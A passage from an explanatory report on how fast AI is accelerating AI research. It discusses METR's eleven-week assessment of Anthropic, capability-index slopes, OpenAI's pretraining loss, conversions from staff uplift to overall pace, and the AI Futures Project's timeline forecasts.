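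Other transcript-based estimates have the same weakness. Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate the effort behind the public code of Codex, OpenAI's agent, and took the median of their noisy answers. Anthropic had earlier estimated from chatbot conversations that Claude cut task time by 80 percent. METR points out that people bring Claude the tasks it does well, even within a single kind of work. A translator may save 80 percent of the time on the paragraphs they give Claude and none on the difficult ones they translate themselves.

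The transcripts are more useful for showing what the trials missed. The person with the highest ratio kept an average of 2.3 main agents running at once on active days, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's 2025 trial timed issues one at a time, which can understate the benefit to someone who runs several agents. But running more agents at once may also lead people to do more work that is less important, and the ratio doesn't distinguish that from a real speedup.

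### What this means for staff surveys

The 2025 trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, even right after finishing the work. The size of their error can't be used as a standard correction for other surveys. According to METR, this is the only study that has collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. Surveys report larger gains than experiments, but most experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier and most surveys are more recent, so better tools explain some of the difference.

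Dividing Anthropic's own figures by the trial's factor of 1.5 would erase the average gain of 50 percent that staff reported in August 2025 and reduce the fourfold gain they reported in March 2026 to about 2.7. The correction is more plausible for the 2025 survey, because those staff were using models only slightly newer than the ones in the trial. It may still be too harsh, since many of them were probably working on newer code. For 2026 there is little basis for choosing any factor. Someone who does in two hours what used to take 20 may have misjudged the 20 hours, but probably did save time.

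The trials and surveys also measure different things. METR's developers mostly chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so the trial comes closer to measuring the gain on tasks they would have done without it. Survey answers can reflect the gain on tasks people take on because they have AI. A perfectly accurate survey could therefore give a higher number than a perfectly run trial.

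### Why the trials don't describe a frontier lab in late 2026

The tools have changed more than anything else. In early 2025, Cursor's agent typically helped with tasks of an hour or two while the developer watched. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, which draws on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes agents completing projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to check. The same agents were much weaker at problems that require strategic judgment. An average speedup measured on two-hour bug fixes doesn't apply to either kind of work.

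He and colleagues also found that the gains were concentrated in repositories created since 2022, with hardly any in older ones. This is consistent with the slowdown on the ten-year-old projects in METR's study, and it suggests that a young company writing new research code would gain more than Google or Microsoft does on old products.

Any new trial at a lab would also need people who can still work well without AI. Becker and colleagues raised the possibility that developers who rely on AI lose some of their unaided skill. If so, a trial would find a large speedup partly because the group without AI had become slower. An Anthropic engineer who has written no code for five months is a poor substitute for a 2022 engineer in that group.

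A lab could avoid this problem by giving each new model to some randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest. Nobody would have to give up AI, and Google has already tested changes to its code completion on thousands of randomly chosen engineers. Such a trial would measure how much the new model improves on the old one, which is closer to what a lab needs to know when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The trial would still need a better measure of output than pull requests.

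## Measuring the pace of AI progress inside a lab

Trials, surveys and counts of code measure the work of the people who build AI models, but a lab can also measure how fast the models themselves improve. It compares the pace before AI did much of the work with the pace now, then estimates how much of the difference is due to AI. This avoids some problems with the other figures, because a model's test scores don't rise when an engineer builds an unneeded dashboard, or finishes a task early and then waits a week for compute. But explaining a change in pace is harder than detecting it, because models can also improve faster when a lab buys more chips, hires more researchers or finds a better way to train.

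### How test scores become a speed

A single benchmark, or standard test, can't track progress for long, because new models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe the statistical method behind it, item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. A common version gives each model an ability θ. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The chance that the model answers correctly is

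1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73 percent if its ability is one unit higher and 88 percent if it is two units higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Not every model has to take every test, as long as the tests overlap enough to put all the models on one scale.

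Anthropic adapted the index for its own use, and METR calls this version AECI. According to the page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

To measure how much progress has sped up, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores of models from an earlier period and another to the scores from a later one, then divides the second slope by the first. Suppose a lab's best model scored 100 in March 2024, 124 in October 2025 and 153 in October 2026. The top score rose by about 15 points a year in the first period and 29 in the second, so progress became about 1.9 times as fast.

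The ratio depends heavily on scores near the point where the lines meet. If the October 2025 model had scored 127 instead of 124, the earlier slope would be 17 points a year, the later one 26, and the ratio only 1.5. An error of three points is quite possible. On Epoch AI's own index, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. A fit through many models is less sensitive to a single score than this example, but Anthropic has released few major models since October 2025.

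The size of a "point" also depends on the formula, so "twice as fast" means twice as fast on this scale. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer dprkay notes that steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete. If that length used to double every six months, a slope twice as steep means it now doubles every three months.

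### Anthropic's own statements, April to November 2026

Anthropic's estimates of its own pace rose over seven months. In April, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it judged that AI was still well short of doubling that pace. The model had scored unusually high on Anthropic's index, but the company attributed the gains it could identify to human effort and gave no details.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy, as changed in July. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its models' overall capabilities at twice the pace of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Because expected improvement counts, Anthropic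 can meet the threshold before its models have improved that fast.

In mid-August, Anthropic published its second risk report, which covers February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence, partly because its models had maxed out the company's best task-based tests. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

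METR read a private version of the same report, and its staff reviewed the section on automated research while they were at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the public version left out. Anthropic's central private estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

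METR's criticism is fair. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but readers could take it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and they couldn't tell from it that the company saw a real chance of having passed the threshold. In April, Redwood Research had asked for Anthropic's institutional view of how much AI was speeding up its work. By August Anthropic had one, but it published only an upper limit.

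The distinction affected a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

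Anthropic's next public numbers were lower than its private August estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and that a system card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) These numbers don't contradict the August estimate, since 1.5 was a minimum and both may describe only certain models.

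In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market debut that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

| Date (2026) | Where | Anthropic's statement on its pace |
|---|---|---|
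| April | System card, Mythos Preview | Well short of a doubling |
| August | Risk report, public version | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2; plausibly above it |
| September | System card, Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card, Haiku | About 1.7 times |
| Early November | Stock market filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
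| November 10 | Amended filing | Threshold met, on the basis of expected progress |

The change in November may reflect different incentives rather than a sudden increase in AI's usefulness. Anthropic has a reason to prefer a low estimate in a safety report. But a company can face lawsuits if it leaves a serious risk out of a filing for investors, so it has a reason to declare one early there. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks METR's findings and Anthropic's policy show that the company had already crossed the threshold.

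### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had criticized Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey of 16 people and, in its May review, had asked for evidence that would show AI progress earlier. In August, Anthropic let METR look for such evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's team worked there between August 12 and October 29, putting in about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

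By its own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR had access to measurements of both main stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. METR also saw how much compute went into each stage, how unreleased models scored on benchmarks, and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or to unreleased models.

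METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. METR called the uncertainty high and said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The slope of AECI is the number that outsiders can examine. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

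"Well-specified tasks" have a clear goal, such as making a program pass its tests. METR says the link between scores on these tasks and ability in the wider world is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. When a model answers almost every question correctly, its score doesn't measure how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty, so its apparent rate of improvement depends on the few hard tests that remain.

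### How the estimate moves with the method

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for noise in the scores, but not for other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

The choice of models had a large effect. When METR fitted the lines to models from all developers, the later slope was only 1.4 times the earlier one. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse by comparison than they were. The policy threshold refers to a doubling, so whether Anthropic has observed one depends a good deal on which explanation is right.

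Another question is whether the index began rising faster or jumped once. Mythos Preview was much stronger than Anthropic's earlier models. If it raised the index once and progress then continued at its old speed, a straight line fitted across the jump would still be steeper. Mowshowitz writes that this reading is defensible based on the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue on the steeper line.

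dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, leaving out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. This version fits the data quite well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for staff to start benefiting from Mythos raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay's guess is that the speedup is about 2 now but was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. The graph can't settle this. Two of the unreleased models date from the same days as public ones and differ from them by less than two points, so they are probably versions of the same models and add little independent evidence.

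All of these versions still show some acceleration, with most estimates between 1.4 and 2. The evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is considerably better than the evidence that they are improving exactly twice as fast.

### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

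The 80 percent applies to the increase in speed. If progress is 2 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI then multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67, which is a better measure of its contribution than 2.

Greenblatt's formula converts serial labor acceleration into overall pace, which allows a rough comparison with the estimates from code output. To raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.67, AI would have to help as much as if staff without it worked about 3.5 times faster. With his alternative exponent of 0.7 for labor, the figure is about 2.7. Kwa's estimate of 2 to 2.5 was for the middle of the year, when staff had weaker models, so the two methods don't disagree badly. But METR's uncertainty is too wide for this comparison to confirm either one. An overall speedup of 1.3 would imply a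 serial labor acceleration of only 1.7, and a speedup of 3 would imply one above 6.

Compute is the most obvious rival explanation, because Anthropic uses far more of it than it did in 2024. But labs were already using more every year during the earlier trend, so compute can explain a steeper slope only if it grew faster than before. METR saw Anthropic's records of training compute and is confident that faster growth did not cause the acceleration. This is one of METR's firmest conclusions, and it matters for the policy, which excludes speedups that come from compute.

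Anthropic's staff tripled within a year, and dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on model capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Hiring at a constant rate would also be part of the old slope, so only faster hiring or better recruits would steepen it. METR reviewed headcount data and quotes 11 researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher's favored explanation was a non-AI factor that Anthropic blacked out. So researchers at the company disagree about the cause, even though they can see the evidence.

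METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80 percent figure applies to the current speedup, so AI's share must have grown during 2026. That growth fits the timing of Anthropic's better agents, but the speedup started before AI was its main cause. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

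METR doesn't appear to have relied on the share of code written by AI or on code output. Neither is in its list of the data it received, although the analyses of AI's speedup could include some counts of code. Lorica's summary mentions performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. In a July note on AI research, METR (2026) had called the production of code "difficult to map to productivity in R&D" and used Anthropic's eightfold figure as its example. In the same note, METR said the fourfold survey result should be interpreted with great caution.

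### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers.

METR published a table of what it saw but couldn't describe publicly. According to Bot Mutiny, the table lists key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would have been the most useful evidence for separating AI's contribution from other causes. An outsider who knew how much compute Anthropic needed each quarter to reach a given level of ability, and how many researchers were working on it, could judge whether the algorithms were improving faster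 than more compute and staff would explain. Without these figures, outsiders have to rely on the AECI graph and METR's statements.

People outside METR and Anthropic can check METR's 1.9 figure by refitting the published AECI scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check the 80 percent figure. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

The unpublished evidence is probably not decisive either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Mowshowitz suggests that METR was allowed to publish only part of its case and that the full case is stronger. That is plausible for the overall speedup, on which METR's conclusions were clearest, but less certain for its cause.

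METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

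### The speedup that reasoning models caused

Before coding agents could do much research, AI progress had already sped up once. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) looked at four measures: Epoch AI's own index, METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, a combined index of math tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then tested each curve on data not used to fit it, mainly by how well the curve predicted the following six months.

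Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. A pair of straight lines fitted the three best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other curves fitted some of the measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

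WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setting that labs had not focused on in training. The measures that did accelerate cover programming and math, where a computer can check answers automatically. Such tasks are easy to use for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check abilities may not have sped up as much. AECI probably has the same weakness, since METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

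The industry's index rose about twice as fast after 2024, and the usual explanation is a new training method that people invented. A doubled slope therefore does not by itself show that AI is doing the research.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied this to METR's assessment after it came out. The 2024 break in the industry's trend was a break in OpenAI's trend, and it appeared industry-wide because OpenAI's models led the field for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. That break was about the same size, with roughly straight lines before and after it, and it is visible in Epoch AI's public index without any unreleased models. So each lab sped up about twofold once, and the leading edge did not speed up fourfold. Perhaps Anthropic got the gain from large-scale reasoning training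 later than OpenAI did.

This would explain both of METR's ratios. Anthropic's own line would become about twice as steep, while the line for all developers, which had already steepened in 2024, would change less (METR found a ratio of 1.4). It also fits METR's view that something other than AI contributed in late 2025. But Anthropic released a model that could reason at length in February 2025, so the delay would have to be in the scale of the training. METR also saw the company's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speedup to AI.

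More data should help separate the explanations. A one-time gain from reasoning training would leave Anthropic's line straight, as it left OpenAI's. If better models are making research faster and faster, the line should keep getting steeper in 2027. dprkay sees a hint of this steepening in the latest models, but also lists reasons it might be noise.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A lab can use pretraining loss as a measure for years, whereas benchmarks have to change as models improve. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

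In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two lines to these losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a model typically gives the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 17 percent a year after it. At those rates, the five months after February brought as much improvement as the three years before.

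A sevenfold speedup is much larger than anything METR found at Anthropic, but it covers only one stage of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later stages of training. So the slow trend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham use as a baseline does not measure how fast OpenAI's models were improving overall.

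The loss data may also contain errors. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. A model that predicts longer pieces gets a different loss even if it is no better. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

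The most convincing alternative to a speedup from AI is a backlog of research and unused computing power. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The loss started to fall faster at almost exactly that time. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and use computing power it had not yet put into pretraining, several times within a few months. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this is what happened.

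A backlog explains why the slope became so steep, since the ratio is 7.1 because the years before 2026 were flat. AI may also have helped to clear the backlog faster, but the curve alone is no evidence of that. If a backlog was the cause, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up.

OpenAI's benchmark scores didn't change in the same way. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of December 5 on why the loss breaks from its trend while Epoch AI's index and the MCI index do not. METR's researchers suggest that some models gain more than others from writing longer chains of thought. A model with much better pretraining but less skill at using long chains of thought could then still score on the old trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less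 thoroughly than its usual research.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shows loss falling over time at both companies and says that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, had said before the article came out that he strongly suspected the unredacted version of METR's assessment contained the same kind of data for Anthropic's models. If he is right, Anthropic published in December a little of what it had removed in November. The curve would help outsiders check how fast Anthropic's pretraining is improving, but not how much AI contributed to the improvement.

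## How forecasters use the labs' figures

To predict when AI research will be fully automated, forecasters need to know how much AI speeds up a lab's research. If AI barely helps, progress over the next few years depends mostly on how many chips the labs can buy and how many people they can hire. If it helps a lot, better models speed up the research that produces the next models, which can bring the date forward by years. Before METR's assessment in November 2026, forecasters had to estimate the speedup by combining staff surveys, trials and conversations with people at the labs.

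### The progress multiplier in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional lab, OpenBrain, and uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up the lab's research. A multiplier of 1.5 means the lab makes as much progress in a week with AI as in a week and a half without it. The multiplier leaves out gains from bigger training runs and accounts for time spent waiting for experiments, so it is much lower than the speedup in labor. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI.

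The scenario had a multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026, under the heading "Coding Automation". It rose to 2 by about the end of the year and to 3 in January 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare their scenario with events by giving each measurable prediction a pace. A metric that takes twelve months to rise as far as the scenario predicted for nine has a pace of 75 percent. In February 2026 the combined pace was about 65 percent, and by July it looked more like 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and how they were combined.

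The speedup from AI lagged far behind the other metrics. By one critic's reading of the February grades, it stood at 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, and the 65 percent average mostly reflected metrics like benchmark scores and data center construction. Part of the shortfall came from the forecasters lowering their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. They still accept that the speedup was behind schedule. The shortfall matters more than the average suggests because the speedup drives the scenario's rapid progress in 2027.

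### From faster staff to faster progress

To compare the labs' figures with a progress multiplier, forecasters have to convert a gain in labor into a gain in research. The formula in Greenblatt's April post for Redwood Research rests on the idea that if staff worked *X* times faster and also had *X* times as much compute for experiments, research would go *X* times faster. Its exponents therefore add up to 1:

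research speed = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If research accounts for two thirds of progress and bigger training runs for the rest, a fourfold labor acceleration makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. To double the overall pace, research must be 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which takes a labor acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. The first three rows below use his central exponent and the two alternatives he finds somewhat plausible. The last row keeps the central exponent but assumes research accounts for only half of progress.

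| Labor exponent | Overall pace if staff are 1.55 times faster | Overall pace if staff are 4 times faster | Acceleration needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 |
| 0.55, research half of progress | 1.14 | 1.57 | 7.4 |

The 1.55 is Greenblatt's own guess for April 2026. It corresponds to a research multiplier of about 1.27, whereas *AI 2027* had forecast 1.5. His guess agrees fairly well with what Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February, that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with about 5 percent six months earlier. If Amodei meant the overall pace, Greenblatt's formula converts that to a serial labor acceleration of about 1.45 to 1.6. In the same month, the median respondent in Anthropic's staff survey reported being twice as productive.

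Anthropic's estimate gives labor a far smaller effect on the pace of progress than Greenblatt's formula does. Anthropic said that doubling the pace would take ten times the observed uplift, which is a factor of about 40 if it meant the fourfold survey result. With Greenblatt's central exponent, a factor of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. For it to only double the pace, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25, below the lowest value he considers. He trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, but even with his low exponent, a 21-fold increase in labor would double the pace.

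As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8 times, equivalent to a labor exponent of about 0.44 in his formula. The two public models therefore differ modestly from each other, while Anthropic's statement differs much more from both. He suggested that Anthropic might have an unpublished model that made it less concerned than public models would, and asked it to publish the model or have a third party review it.

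All of these conversions assume that faster staff can make up for a shortage of compute to a fair degree. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the same weights, research speed would be 1 / (0.55/*L* + 0.45), where *L* is the serial labor acceleration. Staff who work four times as fast would then make research 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast staff would make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast. Someone who thinks the elasticity is 0.5 can therefore accept all of Anthropic's survey results and still think that AI's help with labor will never double the pace of progress.

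### What a true fourfold gain would have meant

Greenblatt wrote in April that if he came to believe that serial labor acceleration was 4, his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough at coding that the leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. His median for AI matching people at AI research as a whole would fall from five years to 2.5.

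Most of this change would come from having less progress left to make, rather than from faster progress. If the models of April 2026 produced a fourfold gain, he would conclude that they were much closer to automating research than he had thought. This is why a staff survey can change a forecast so much.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed the same evidence that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He also doubted the fourfold figure, because METR had found that developers overestimate AI's help and Anthropic's survey favored heavy users. He instead used a speedup of about 1.6 times, which he converted to an overall pace of about 1.2 times. He wrote that this was "just starting to get noticeable". In the AI Futures Project's default model, it left about two more years before progress took off.

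Todd also doubted that help from AI explained why Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Staff had built it with the help of older, weaker models, and the gains they reported with Claude Opus 4.6 were too small to explain the jump. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute, or that the score was a fluke. Greenblatt argued that if weaker models had in fact caused a large acceleration, Mythos Preview should cause an even larger one, so Anthropic should not be reassured that it was built with older models.

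### Turning survey answers into dates

At first, the AI Futures Project made little use of the labs' figures in its forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* model in December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The new model used METR's time horizons to estimate when this milestone, which it calls the Automated Coder, would arrive. Time horizons measure the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person.

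Time horizons also led to the next revision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Lifland now thought that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

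By August the group preferred a different starting point. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the speedup that AI gives software engineers at the leading labs. The simplest version assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If the uplift now is *u*, the gain doubles every *d* months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

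*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The other rows below use different values in the same formula.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder arrives |
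|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4, as in the staff survey | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04, as in METR's follow-up trial | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

Doubling the present uplift from 2 to 4 brings the date forward by only eight months. If the gain takes twice as long to double, the date moves back by almost two years. The forecast therefore depends more on how fast the survey answers are rising than on how high they are, so a constant exaggeration in those answers affects it less than one might expect.

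The estimated rate of increase is also based on figures from Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the rise at 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the gain doubled about every two months. They lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland, who thought the rise was slower. Greenblatt's guesses, about 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.55 for Mythos Preview, imply a doubling time of roughly five months.

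The seven-month trend is fragile. Starting it from 1.5, the average that staff reported in August 2025, would make the doubling time 2.7 months instead of two. The surveys also reached different people and probably asked different questions. Kokotajlo argues that biased answers would distort the trend only if the bias had grown a lot. But it may well have grown, because the gap between speed and value widens as AI gets faster and people take on more work they would not have done by hand. The true doubling time is probably longer than the surveys suggest, which is a good reason for him to use five months.

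The full forecasts add feedback from faster research, along with revenue, time horizons and each author's judgment. In August the median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Their 80 percent ranges were much wider than the gaps between their medians, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to 2070.

### What moved in November

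METR's assessment gave forecasters an estimate of the overall pace that didn't depend on converting survey answers. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) put AI's own contribution at a 1.7-fold speedup. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

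They calculated that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though three months earlier they had described it as running behind. Part of that lead depends on how the numbers are converted. With Greenblatt's weights, an overall pace of 1.7 requires a research multiplier of about 2, which the scenario reaches around the end of 2026, so the lead would be closer to one or two months. With either conversion, uplift was no longer behind the scenario.

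The whole team now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50 percent chance before 2029. The team also puts the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

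| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

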